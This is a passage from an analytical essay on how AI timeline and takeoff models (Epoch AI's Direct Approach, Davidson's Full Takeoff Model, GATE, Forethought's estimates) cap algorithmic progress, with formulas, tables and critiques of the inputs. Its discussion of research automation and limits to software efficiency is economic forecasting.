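|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 2033 | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| 2036 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 4.95 |
| 2037 | 5.48 | 5.21 | 5.13 |
| 2040 | 6.57 | 5.21 | 5.21 |

The largest gap between the curve and the hard stop equals about half a year of algorithmic progress, and it disappears within three years of the crossing. Replacing κ with a hard stop would hardly change the results.

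The curve also implies that researchers would get almost no warning of the cap. When the trend is one OOM below the cap, less than three years before crossing it, progress still runs at 95% of its original speed. If progress followed this curve, a decade of steady measurements would fit a cap of 5 OOMs as well as a cap of 12. The curve is a strong assumption about how gains from research run out, and Epoch AI does not argue for it.

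### Differences between the text and the formulas

Epoch AI's page gives two base rates, and the dates above depend on which one is used. The main text has 0.4 OOMs a year with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, whereas the appendix has a mean of 0.55 and an interval of 0.35 to 0.75. The update log explains the difference, as the appendix interval matches one that Epoch AI took from an internal poll and replaced with the computer vision estimate on 31 July 2023. With a base rate of 0.4 and the same multiplier, progress slows to about 0.27 OOMs a year, and the trend reaches the median cap around 2042 instead of 2036.

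The appendix's spending growth rates are also out of date. They match an interval of 34% to 91% a year, which Epoch AI replaced with a much higher one in October 2023. The published median of 2029 therefore probably uses newer inputs than the printed formulas, so calculations that combine the two are approximate.

The text uses 2023 as the base year and the formula uses 2022, but this mismatch matters less. It adds one year of algorithmic progress, or about 0.37 OOMs, which is negligible compared with the cap's 80% interval of nearly 10 OOMs. Because physical compute is also growing, the extra year brings the forecast date forward by only a few months.

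### What the cap can change

In a simulation with median inputs, the algorithmic trend adds about 2.6 OOMs by 2029, half the median cap. The median forecast date is about seven years before the trend reaches the cap, or about thirteen years at the slower rate. The next table compares the published probability of TAI with the share of all simulations in which the trend has reached the cap.

| Year | Published probability of TAI | Share of simulations in which the trend has reached the cap |
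|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 57% | 24% |
| 2050 | 85% | 77% |
| 2100 | 91% | 97% |

The last column uses the appendix's rate. With the main text's rate, the shares are lower, at about 19% by 2030 and 68% by 2050. With either rate, a minority of simulations draw a cap low enough to delay even an early date, so the cap can move the median only slightly.

The requirement has a much larger effect on the median. *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' May 2024 guide to the model, reports the effect of changing inputs in a version whose median was 2033. Multiplying both ends of the interval for the number of tokens by ten moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges need only two to five times as much text as an ideal judge moved it to 2076. The guide reports no test of the cap.

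The probability rises by 28 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 but by only 6 in the next fifty years, because by then most simulations have used up their fast sources of growth. Without a cap, the median trend would supply about 10 OOMs of algorithmic improvement by 2050 and 23 by 2084, the forecast's 90th percentile. With the median cap, it supplies 5.2 by either date.

Epoch AI's impact report gives a range of 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP for the requirement. The model's 2023 training run costs $61 million and performs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15.6 OOMs short of the upper end. At the medians, spending can add 3.4 OOMs before it reaches the limit on its share of world output, specialised hardware can add 2.4, and algorithms can add 5.2. The remaining 4.6 OOMs would have to come from economic growth and general improvements in chips. If the algorithmic cap were 12 OOMs, the top of the polled interval,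 then spending, specialised hardware and algorithms would close the gap with 2 OOMs to spare. The 90th percentile, and the 9% of simulations that have not produced TAI by 2100, therefore depend heavily on the staff poll.

They also depend on an assumption that the poll did not cover. The simulation draws the cap independently of the requirement, so a requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP gets the same range of caps as one of 10²⁷. Cotra gave larger caps to larger requirements, reasoning that an inefficient starting point leaves more room for improvement. If larger requirements do have larger caps, the Direct Approach allows too little algorithmic progress in the simulations that make up its late tail.

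The cap could matter sooner if AI speeds up research, because the trend would reach the cap earlier and the cap would not rise. The essay on the compute-based framework calls the model conservative partly because it extrapolates from past growth rates despite this possibility. If algorithms had improved at twice the median rate since 2022, the trend would reach the median cap in 2029, the same year as the median forecast.

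### A second cap, with an argument behind it

Epoch AI also caps the gains from hardware specialisation, which is designing chips around the calculations that AI uses. The cap is a factor of 250, or 2.4 OOMs, on top of general improvements in chips. At the median growth rate of 0.1 OOMs a year, these gains reach the cap around 2046, a decade after algorithmic gains reach theirs.

Epoch AI gives reasons for its hardware cap. Google's first TPU, an early specialised chip, ran 15 to 30 times faster than a graphics processor of its day that lacked specialised features, and later versions added roughly another factor of ten. More specialised cores and lower numerical precision might still bring 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. The cap of 250 is a generous reading of that evidence, and a reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong, which isn't possible with the cap on algorithms. However, the hardware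 cap is a single number, so the simulation ignores any uncertainty about it.

The printed formula for hardware takes the larger of the accumulated gain and the limit, but a cap requires the smaller. Read literally, the formula would apply the full 250-fold gain at the start and set no maximum afterwards. The accompanying text describes a limit, so this is almost certainly an error in the write-up.

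### What an internal poll can justify

A poll is a reasonable way to record uncertainty about a quantity nobody has measured. The people Epoch AI asked were unusually well placed to answer, since their job was measuring trends in AI. Epoch AI turned their answers into a distribution, which avoided the fault critics found in Cotra's model, where each cap is a single guess. The poll is good enough for estimating the median date, because almost any cap in the interval gives a similar date.

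The poll could only reflect evidence that Epoch AI's staff already had. The impact report implies that there were about a dozen of them at the end of 2023, since Epoch AI planned to hire two to four people to reach a staff of 14 to 16. Colleagues who read the same papers and discuss them with each other are likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Epoch AI did not publish the wording of the question, the number of answers or the reasons behind them alongside the model. The wording could matter a good deal, because someone asked how far today's kind of neural network can improve might reasonably give a much lower figure than someone asked about any method of machine learning.

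How Epoch AI combined the answers could matter as well. For the slowdown factor and the number of tokens, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged their colleagues' estimates using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, whichever they thought more appropriate. Suppose one respondent put the cap at 3 OOMs and another at 12. The arithmetic mean would be 7.5 OOMs and the geometric mean 6, which changes the maximum gain by a factor of about 30.

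The staff's original poll put the base rate of algorithmic progress at 0.35 to 0.75 OOMs a year. The estimate from image recognition (0.4) and the later one from language models (0.45) both fall in the lower half of that interval, so the staff did fairly well on a quantity that researchers can measure. No similar check exists for the cap, because nobody can run an experiment to find the most that algorithms will ever achieve. Even the slowdown factor, which Epoch AI considers perhaps its most subjective input, could be tested. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

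Outside forecasters could at least make the answers more independent. Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (April 2023), which Epoch AI commissioned or hosted, remarked that it did not seem difficult to commission forecasts for the framework's inputs once the framework existed. The XPT came close to doing this. When Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, entered the superforecasters' answers on spending and on the base rate (0.09 to 0.2 OOMs a year), the median moved from 2036 to 2065. As with the rerun of Cotra's model, the tournament had no question about a cap, so the staff's figure stayed in place. It probably mattered less this time, because at the superforecasters' rate, reduced by the median multiplier, the trend would not reach the cap of 5.2 OOMs until about 2076.

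*GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation and economic growth, lets users impose or relax upper bounds on hardware and software efficiency. This makes it easy to see how much a forecast depends on the cap, but users still have to find a number for it.

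## The Full Takeoff Model: progress that depends on research effort

Cotra and Epoch AI both extend a trend in algorithmic progress and stop it at a cap. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, algorithms instead improve through research by people and machines, and they improve faster when research effort grows faster. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson forecasts research spending and then uses a standard equation from growth economics to calculate how much progress that spending produces.

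His main question was how long "takeoff" would take, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI that can perform virtually all the tasks is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a somewhat higher bar than TAI. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP and training AI that could automate 20% of tasks would take 10³² FLOP. He calls this 4-OOM difference the effective FLOP gap. Epoch AI coded the model and built a website where users can enter their own inputs, which it introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

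### The research equation

The model uses the equation of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker for the algorithmic gain A and research effort E, with φ in place of their 1 − β:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ · A^φ.

When λ is below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Adding up E^λ over all past years gives the cumulative research input, Q, and solving the equation gives

A = k · Q^r, with r = 1/(1 − φ) and k a constant.

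The exponent r measures the returns to research, so A grows r times as fast as Q. Davidson's default r is 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware progress measured in FLOP per dollar.

He estimated both by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of cumulative research. For software, the historical data suggested about 2.5. But most of those data came from narrow tasks, and Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithms for training AGI improve more slowly, doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years. That roughly halved the returns, so his default includes the same judgement as Cotra's halving times, but expressed through the returns to research. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

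Until AI can automate about 6% of tasks, human effort in software research grows by about 20% a year. Investors then "wake up" to the technology's potential, and growth rises to 25%. If cumulative research grows at 25% a year and returns are 1.25, algorithms improve by about 31% a year, a doubling every 2.2 years.

### When AI does the research

While people do the research, r affects only how fast algorithms improve. Once AI does the research, better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on the same chips, and r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

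Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take one year to double the cumulative research input. With returns of 1.25, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.4, so the same chips can run about 2,400 researchers. The second doubling takes twice as much work, but 2.4 times as many researchers do it, so they finish in ten months. With returns of 0.8, the chips can run only about 1,740 researchers, so the second doubling takes nearly fourteen months. The table continues the example with a fixed stock of chips.

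| Returns (r) | First doubling of research | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 year | 1.15 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.25 | 1 year | 0.84 years | 0.5 years | 0.21 years |

With returns of 1.25, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 6.3 years. Davidson calls this a software-only singularity and notes that in practice returns would worsen before progress became infinite. The evidence does not show whether returns are above or below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* later gave a median estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

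In the model, AI takes over research tasks from humans one by one as the largest training run grows, until it performs them all. In a simplified version, research effort is E = L^(1−f) · C^f, where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute available to AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI performs. In the full model, tasks that only humans can do also limit the gains from automating the rest. Automating half of all tasks multiplies research output by at least 2 and at most 8. Some software research also requires experiments, which take physical compute however many AI researchers there are. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI's contribution shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5.

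### The ceilings

The model caps software efficiency, hardware efficiency, and the share of world output that can go to research or to buying compute. In an appendix to his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains how the efficiency caps work. Progress is impossible at a physical limit, so the model lowers the returns to research, r, by a constant amount for each order of magnitude (OOM) of progress, until r reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is 6 OOMs away and r is 2 today, then r is 1 after 3 OOMs.

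In general, if the ceiling is L OOMs away and returns start at r₀, returns after s OOMs of progress are r₀ · (1 − s/L). Solving for the total gain gives

s = L · (1 − exp(−r₀ · q / L)),

where q is the growth in cumulative research, also in OOMs. The formula resembles the one in the Direct Approach, but it acts on OOMs instead of multiples, so it slows progress from the start. In the Direct Approach, algorithms still improve at 95% of their original speed one OOM below the cap. In Davidson's model, with a ceiling of 5 OOMs, returns one OOM below it are a fifth of what they were.

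The next table gives the factor by which cumulative research must grow to achieve a given software gain, with starting returns of 1.25. The figures come from applying the formula; Davidson did not publish them.

| Software gain | No ceiling | Ceiling of 12 OOMs | Ceiling of 7 OOMs | Ceiling of 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 6× | 7× | 7× | 8× |
| 3 OOMs | 250× | 580× | 1,400× | 4,600× |
| 4 OOMs | 1,600× | 7,800× | 56,000× | 2.7 million× |

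If cumulative research grows by 25% a year, a gain of 3 OOMs takes 22 years without a ceiling, 29 years with a ceiling of 7 OOMs and 34 years with a ceiling of 5 OOMs. A ceiling can therefore delay progress by a decade even if software never reaches it.

Davidson found that the hardware ceiling makes no significant difference to his results as long as it is at least 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar. He estimated that a then-current chip performing 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rented for about a dollar an hour, which is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The 10²⁵ threshold is about 7.5 OOMs higher than that, while Cotra allowed hardware prices to improve by only 6 OOMs.

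The finding does not necessarily apply to software, because returns to software research are much lower. With a ceiling 7.5 OOMs away, a gain of 3 OOMs in hardware takes 1.5 times as much cumulative research as it would with no ceiling. The same gain in software takes 4.6 times as much.

Davidson gives the ceilings' values and his reasons for them in the interactive version, under "additional parameters", separately from the explanation of the mechanism. The software ceiling can be roughly estimated from the model's output. In a 2025 recalculation that changed other inputs, software efficiency rose by 6 to 7 OOMs in the two years around full automation. The ceiling must allow at least that much improvement plus the gains from earlier years, which puts it above the largest of Cotra's caps (5 OOMs) and the median cap in Epoch AI's poll (5.2).

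### Before or after full automation

Davidson's simulations suggest that software reaches a ceiling of this size only after full automation. In them, the median doubling time of software efficiency is 2.9 years a decade before AI can automate all tasks, 2.4 years five years before, 1.2 years two years before and 0.2 years one year before. If full automation arrives in 2043, adding up these rates from 2022 gives roughly 3 OOMs of progress before the final year and at least 1.5 more during it. These totals are rough because each doubling time is a median across many simulations.

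Progress could be much faster after full automation. Davidson imagines a case in which doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years and developers can run 100 million AI researchers, so the first doubling takes weeks. He expects that if returns to research are high enough, software could approach its physical limits within months. In his model, the ceiling therefore mostly determines how capable AI becomes soon after AGI and has much less effect on when AGI arrives.

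Declining returns can still change the course of takeoff well before software nears the ceiling. Returns that start at 1.25 fall below 1 a fifth of the way there, which is after 2 OOMs if the ceiling is 10 OOMs. By the calculation above, software would already have improved by more than that before full automation. With the same ceiling, returns that start at 2.5 stay above 1 for the first 6 OOMs. Davidson puts the probability of a temporary software-only singularity at about 65%, which fits the historical estimate of 2.5 much better than his default of 1.25.

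A reviewer of Davidson's report raised a different problem with using any single number for software gains. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* starts from an experiment in which the Transformer's compute saving over the older LSTM grew with scale. If that pattern held, the saving from the same change of architecture would be about 150 times larger at the scale of AGI (10³⁶ FLOP) than at the scale of 2022 training runs (10²⁴ FLOP). Three such changes could add a factor of several million. The size of the effect is a guess, because it extrapolates across 12 OOMs from one experiment at very small scale. But if the direction is right, a ceiling based on gains at today's scale would be too low.

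### What moves the dates most

Davidson tested each input by moving it from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. The compute requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. Neither efficiency ceiling is among the seven inputs he lists as most important. The instructions in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* code repository confirm that the ranking is by effect on the length of takeoff, not on the date of AGI.

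The table gives Davidson's dates for three compute requirements, alongside the dates from Cotra's framework.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | TAI in Cotra's framework | Full automation in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising or lowering the requirement by 3 OOMs moves the date by six years, slightly more than the two to five years Davidson estimates for faster software progress. The best-guess date moves about five years earlier if developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think for longer. That probably explains why users of the interactive version usually give its forecast as 2040.

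Part of the requirement's effect comes from how the model spaces its compute thresholds for each level of automation, which it calculates from the requirement and the gap alone. If a user raises the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widens the gap to 7 OOMs, the threshold for 20% of tasks stays at 10³² FLOP, but the threshold for 5% falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹. The easiest tasks become easier to automate, which the evidence about hard tasks doesn't support, and investors start ramping up spending about two and a half years sooner as a result.

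Across 10,000 simulations that vary the inputs together, the median date of full automation is 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, presumably from another version. With the same distribution of requirements, Cotra's framework gives 2053. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and about two to faster growth in spending. Replacing Cotra's six caps with a distant ceiling may account for some of the rest, since her caps delay her median by about three years.

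The reviewer objected to testing inputs one at a time, because the effect of one can depend on the values of the others, and asked for tests of inputs in pairs. This objection is especially relevant to the ceiling. At the best-guess inputs, AI begins to accelerate research several years before full automation and can multiply research input enough to offset falling returns. Davidson thinks that avoiding AGI until 2060 probably requires both a high requirement and a narrow gap. In simulations with both, AI contributes little until the end, so human researchers have to supply most of the software progress. A ceiling of 5 to 7 OOMs delays AGI by years in these simulations, but a test that starts from the best guesses would not show the delay.

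### The 2025 recalculation

In 2025 a user of the model replaced two sets of inputs with newer estimates, which moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. The first set covered the speed of progress, where the original model had effective compute growing about 2.5× a year. In Epoch AI's data it grew about 12× a year, with physical compute growing 4–5× and algorithms improving 3×. Updating these inputs alone moved the date to late 2034.

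The second change lowered the training requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². The recalculation assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and that training one took the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP with the model's base-year algorithms. It then applied Davidson's gap of 6 OOMs between automating 1% and 100% of tasks. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Three scenarios with different growth rates and levels of current automation gave 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of 2030.

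Neither change involves a ceiling. Going from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³² is an increase of 5.3 OOMs, which takes about five years at 12× a year without any help from AI. Algorithms supply about 2.3 of those OOMs, so a software ceiling of 7 or more OOMs would not be reached before full automation. The 2.5% figure is the least certain input. Its plausible range was 1% to 10%, and the recalculation describes the estimate as hard to ground in data. But the forecast does not depend heavily on it. On Davidson's automation curve, raising the guess from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by only about one OOM, or about a year of growth at 12×.

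### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* also makes hardware and software efficiency depend on research investment. It adds costs for quickly expanding the stock of chips and other capital, so a burst of research does not immediately lead to a much larger supply of computing power. Users can change the upper bounds on efficiency, the returns to research, and the requirement for full automation.

Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman AI's advantages in speed and quality. He also could not tell how it handles the fall in software returns as research approaches the limits. This matters because an upper bound does not determine how hard progress becomes on the way to it. With a bound of 7 OOMs and initial returns of 1.25, a gain of 4 OOMs requires cumulative research to grow 1,600-fold if returns hold steady until the bound. If returns decline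 steadily, as in Davidson's model, it requires 56,000-fold growth.

### Can diminishing returns replace a cap?

If each improvement makes the next one harder, a separate cap may look redundant. Whether it is depends on who does the research.

Diminishing returns alone do not cap software improvement if research effort keeps growing exponentially. With returns of 1.25 and cumulative research growing by 25% a year, software improves by 10.6 OOMs between 2022 and 2100. Cotra's halving times give about as much improvement by 2100 without her caps, so the model leads to the same absurd requirements.

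The result changes if research effort stops growing. Suppose annual research grows by 25% a year until 2042 and then stays constant. Algorithms improve by 2.7 OOMs in the first twenty years and by only 1.5 in the next fifty-eight, for a total of 4.2 OOMs by 2100. This total is close to Cotra's cap of 4 OOMs for the long-horizon hypothesis, but it comes from a limit on research budgets. A forecaster who assumes that humans do all the research can reasonably leave out the cap, because there is better evidence about how many researchers the world could employ than about how good algorithms can get.

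Once AIs can do the research, the number of people no longer limits it. If returns to research are above 1, the equation gives infinite progress in a finite time even with no new chips, so the model needs a ceiling to produce a usable answer. If returns are below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down, and a forecaster might not need a ceiling. Estimates of returns fall on both sides of 1, so a model that covers the whole range needs a ceiling.

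Past data are unlikely to show whether returns are already falling towards a limit. With a ceiling of 7 OOMs, the first OOM of progress lowers returns from 1.25 to 1.07. That drop is small compared with Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6, so researchers could measure steady returns for years while the ceiling was already slowing progress.

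## Forethought's estimates of the distance to the limit

Davidson's model needs a software ceiling, but his research equation does not determine where it is. Cotra set her caps by judgement, and Epoch AI polled its staff. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to justify a number by comparing AI training with human learning. People learn with far less computation than developers use to train an AI system, so algorithms should have at least that much room to improve. The brain is probably not the best possible learner, which would leave room for further improvement.

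### From a human lifetime to 12 OOMs

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), a rough research note, gives the shortest version of the argument. It covers better software, better chips and more chips, and sets aside human constraints such as regulation.

The software estimate starts from the amount of computation involved in human learning. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put it at about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 30 years at Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain.

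Forethought compared human learning with the training of GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. It assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gives 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6. If each of the model's FLOP is as useful as one of the brain's, its training is 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and the limit is at least that far away.

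Forethought then added 4 to 10 OOMs for better data than people get and better learning algorithms than the brain's. The total is 9 to 15 OOMs. The midpoint of 12 is 7 OOMs more than Cotra's largest cap and about equal to the top of the 80% interval from Epoch AI's poll.

The comparison depends on a language model and a person ending up equally capable. But a trained model knows about more subjects than any person could study, and it has gaps that no competent adult has. Forethought acknowledged that the model's computations might be more or less useful than a brain's and treated them as equal to make a rough estimate.

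### Starting from AI that automates research

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden wrote Forethought's 2025 paper on the size and speed of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. They measured the distance to the limit from a more definite starting point, the first AI that can fully automate AI research. By their definition, a company could use this AI to replace every researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

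Forethought assumed that training this system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. Forethought's definition also supports the assumption that the system's FLOP are as useful as a brain's. A developer that can train on 10²¹ FLOP per second can run the equivalent of a million brains on the same chips. Divided among 1,000 researchers, that gives each the equivalent of 1,000 brains, or roughly 30 copies running at 30 times human speed.

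The gap to human learning is then 4 OOMs, which Davidson and Houlden widened to a range of 2 to 6 because both figures are uncertain. Adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs for gains beyond the brain gives 6 to 16. They drew the distance uniformly from that range in their simulations, with a median of 11. Effective training compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so they also describe the range as 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

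These figures are measured from the arrival of the automated researcher, so they are not directly comparable with caps measured from 2020 or 2023. If algorithms improve by 0.45 OOMs a year and the automated researcher arrives in 2030, the median limit is about 14 OOMs above the 2023 level.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that developers could get 6 to 16 OOMs more out of a fixed amount of training compute. They expect a much smaller limit on how far developers could reduce the compute needed to train the same system. Cutting a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP by 11 OOMs, for example, would leave 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a brain performs in less than two minutes.

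A forecaster therefore can't simply replace Cotra's 2-OOM cap on the lifetime hypothesis with 11 OOMs. The larger cap is more defensible for a requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP, which developers would meet with very large runs. Cotra likewise gives higher requirements larger caps.

### The gains beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven reasons why a machine could learn more efficiently than a person and guess a multiplier for each.

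| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 | Extrapolation from a scaling law for language models |
| Little of what a person experiences is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | Arithmetic on hours of focused study |
| Teachers and datasets could be much better | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| The brain must obey physical constraints that software can avoid | 3 to 100 | Guess |
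| People vary widely, and the best traits could be combined | 3 to 10 | Rough conversion of IQ points into compute |
| Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| AI copies could coordinate better than people do through language | 3 to 10 | Guess |

The low ends multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and because some of the gains may overlap. For example, better teaching may partly consist of cutting out irrelevant material. The choice of 10 rather than 8 or 12 does not follow from the total, so the top of their range is a judgement, as were the estimates that produced the total.

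The three gains with some evidence behind them make up about half the total, whether the low or the high estimates are added up. The gain from study time arises because nobody studies for more than about eight hours a day, while a machine can learn around the clock. The conversion for human variation assumes that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning adds about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation.

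The largest item, the brain's shortage of data, is based on the same scaling law as Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which says a language model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between nerve cells), which Davidson and Houlden treat as parameters, and it receives about 10⁹ data points in 30 years if each second counts as one. By this standard, it has far too many parameters for its data. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI calculated that a network with a better ratio of parameters to data could reach the same loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

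That figure is doubtful. Applied to a brain's parameters and data, the same formula implies that a network with about 250 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens, would match the brain. GPT-2, released in 2019, had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Eth and Davidson say that it largely babbles. So the formula does not transfer to brains as it stands.

Part of the problem may be that a second of experience contains more than one token's worth of information. If it contained 1,000 tokens' worth, the matching network would need about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the brain uses, so there would be no saving. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different scaling law, and their lower bound of 10 allows for it. The case for a large gain here is mostly biological. Animals do not live long enough to take in as much data as a large brain could use.

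The brain has physical constraints that software does not, but nobody knows how much removing them would help. Signals in a brain travel slowly through three-dimensional space, while a program's design does not have to follow a physical layout. A brain also cannot use one set of connections in several places, as the Transformer does. Each synapse changes in response to local activity, whereas the standard training method adjusts every parameter using the error of the whole network. However, evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together, which AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

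None of these considerations shows why the upper bound should be 100 rather than 10,000. Davidson and Houlden say the gains from escaping physical constraints and from better learning algorithms could plausibly exceed their upper estimates, and they call the distance to the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty". They also give a reason to suspect that the whole range is too high. The largest historical efficiency gain they found, for GPT-2's level of performance, was about 2 OOMs in three years, and the middle of their range is more than five times that.

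### What the limit does in the simulation

The simulation starts on the day a company begins using the automated researcher and holds computing power fixed, so it cannot predict when that day will arrive. The limit affects how much progress follows and how long that progress lasts.

Each time software doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

2^(p · (1/r − 1)).

Here r is the returns to research, with a median of 1.2, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when AI labour doubles, with a median of 0.3. As in Davidson's earlier model, r falls steadily to zero at the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after less than 2 orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on.

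Davidson and Houlden ran the model with limits 7, 10.5 and 14 years of progress away. The more distant limits let software accelerate for longer and level off higher. The following table shows the size of the effect. Davidson and Houlden did not publish these figures, which were calculated from their equations using the median initial speed-up, an eightfold increase in the pace of software progress from half an order of magnitude a year.

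| Distance to the limit | Gain after 1 year, r = 1.2 | Gain after 3 years, r = 1.2 | Gain after 1 year, r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 5.6 OOMs | 6.6 OOMs |
| 11 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs | 7.3 OOMs | 9.9 OOMs |
| 14 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs | 8.4 OOMs | 12.5 OOMs |

At the median returns, doubling the distance from 7 to 14 OOMs adds only 0.7 OOMs to the first year's progress, because falling returns slow the research long before it reaches either limit. The difference grows to almost 3 OOMs by the third year. With returns of 2.4, software gets close to any of these limits within a year, so the limit nearly determines the outcome.

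Davidson and Houlden found, across all their simulations, a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten. Compressing ten years into one requires a limit more than 10 orders of magnitude away and returns that stay high until software is close to the limit. Compressing thirty years into one would require a limit about 30 orders of magnitude away, or a change of paradigm that brings progress without a matching gain in effective compute.

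The assumed distance to the limit also affects the estimate of returns, but the simulations don't account for this. Davidson and Houlden estimated current returns at 1.7, then reduced them to 1.2 for the 3 OOMs of progress they expected by 2030, assuming a limit about 10 OOMs away. If the limit were 6 OOMs away, the same method would give 0.85 in 2030, and AI research would slow down from the start. A limit 16 OOMs away would give about 1.4.

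Forethought's simulations draw returns and distance independently, so they often pair a close limit with high returns. If closer limits tend to go with lower returns, the simulations underestimate the probability of both very small and very large intelligence explosions.

Forethought also considers that earlier AI systems would speed up research before full automation and use up some of the easy improvements, leaving software closer to its limit when the simulation starts. Its broad conclusions do not change in a variant of the model that includes this gradual build-up.

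### Which figure for human learning?

Each additional OOM of compute required for human learning reduces the distance to the limit by one OOM. Cotra's lifetime requirement starts at 10²⁸ FLOP and never falls below 10²⁶. The next table recalculates Davidson and Houlden's estimate by measuring the gap from their 10²⁸ FLOP system to each of these figures and to an intermediate 10²⁷ FLOP, then adding their 4 to 10 OOMs.

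| Figure used for human-level learning | Gap from 10²⁸ FLOP | Total distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the brain's own computation | 4 OOMs | 8 to 14 OOMs |
| 10²⁶, Cotra's lowest lifetime requirement | 2 OOMs | 6 to 12 OOMs |
| 10²⁷ | 1 OOM | 5 to 11 OOMs |
| 10²⁸, Cotra's 2020 lifetime requirement | none | 4 to 10 OOMs |

Forethought's 10²⁴ is what a learner as good as the brain would need, if the estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is right. Cotra's 10²⁸ is a guess at what machine learning needed in 2020, so it already includes the inefficiency that Forethought wants to measure. Replacing 10²⁴ with 10²⁸ would assume that machines can never learn as efficiently as people.

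Cotra's figures are still a reason for caution about the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain. She thought engineers would close only half of the 4-OOM gap between machines and the brain by 2100, while Davidson and Houlden expect that software can close the whole gap and then improve by at least another 4 OOMs.

The estimate also depends on how much compute is used to train the AI system being compared with human learning. The March note's estimate of 5 OOMs fell to 4 in the paper because the training run shrank from 10²⁹ to 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers automated AI research with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest when Eth and Davidson wrote, only 2 OOMs would separate the system from human learning. More efficient algorithms would have made the system possible sooner, but they would also have used up part of the improvement available afterwards.

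### Should evolution's computation count?

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out whatever the brain inherits. A writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience raised this point in reply to readers of their forum essay, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, who saw the brain as proof that better algorithms exist. Developers often take a network trained on one task and adapt it to another, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. Evolution may have prepared the brain in a similar way, since many animals can function from their first day with very little learning.

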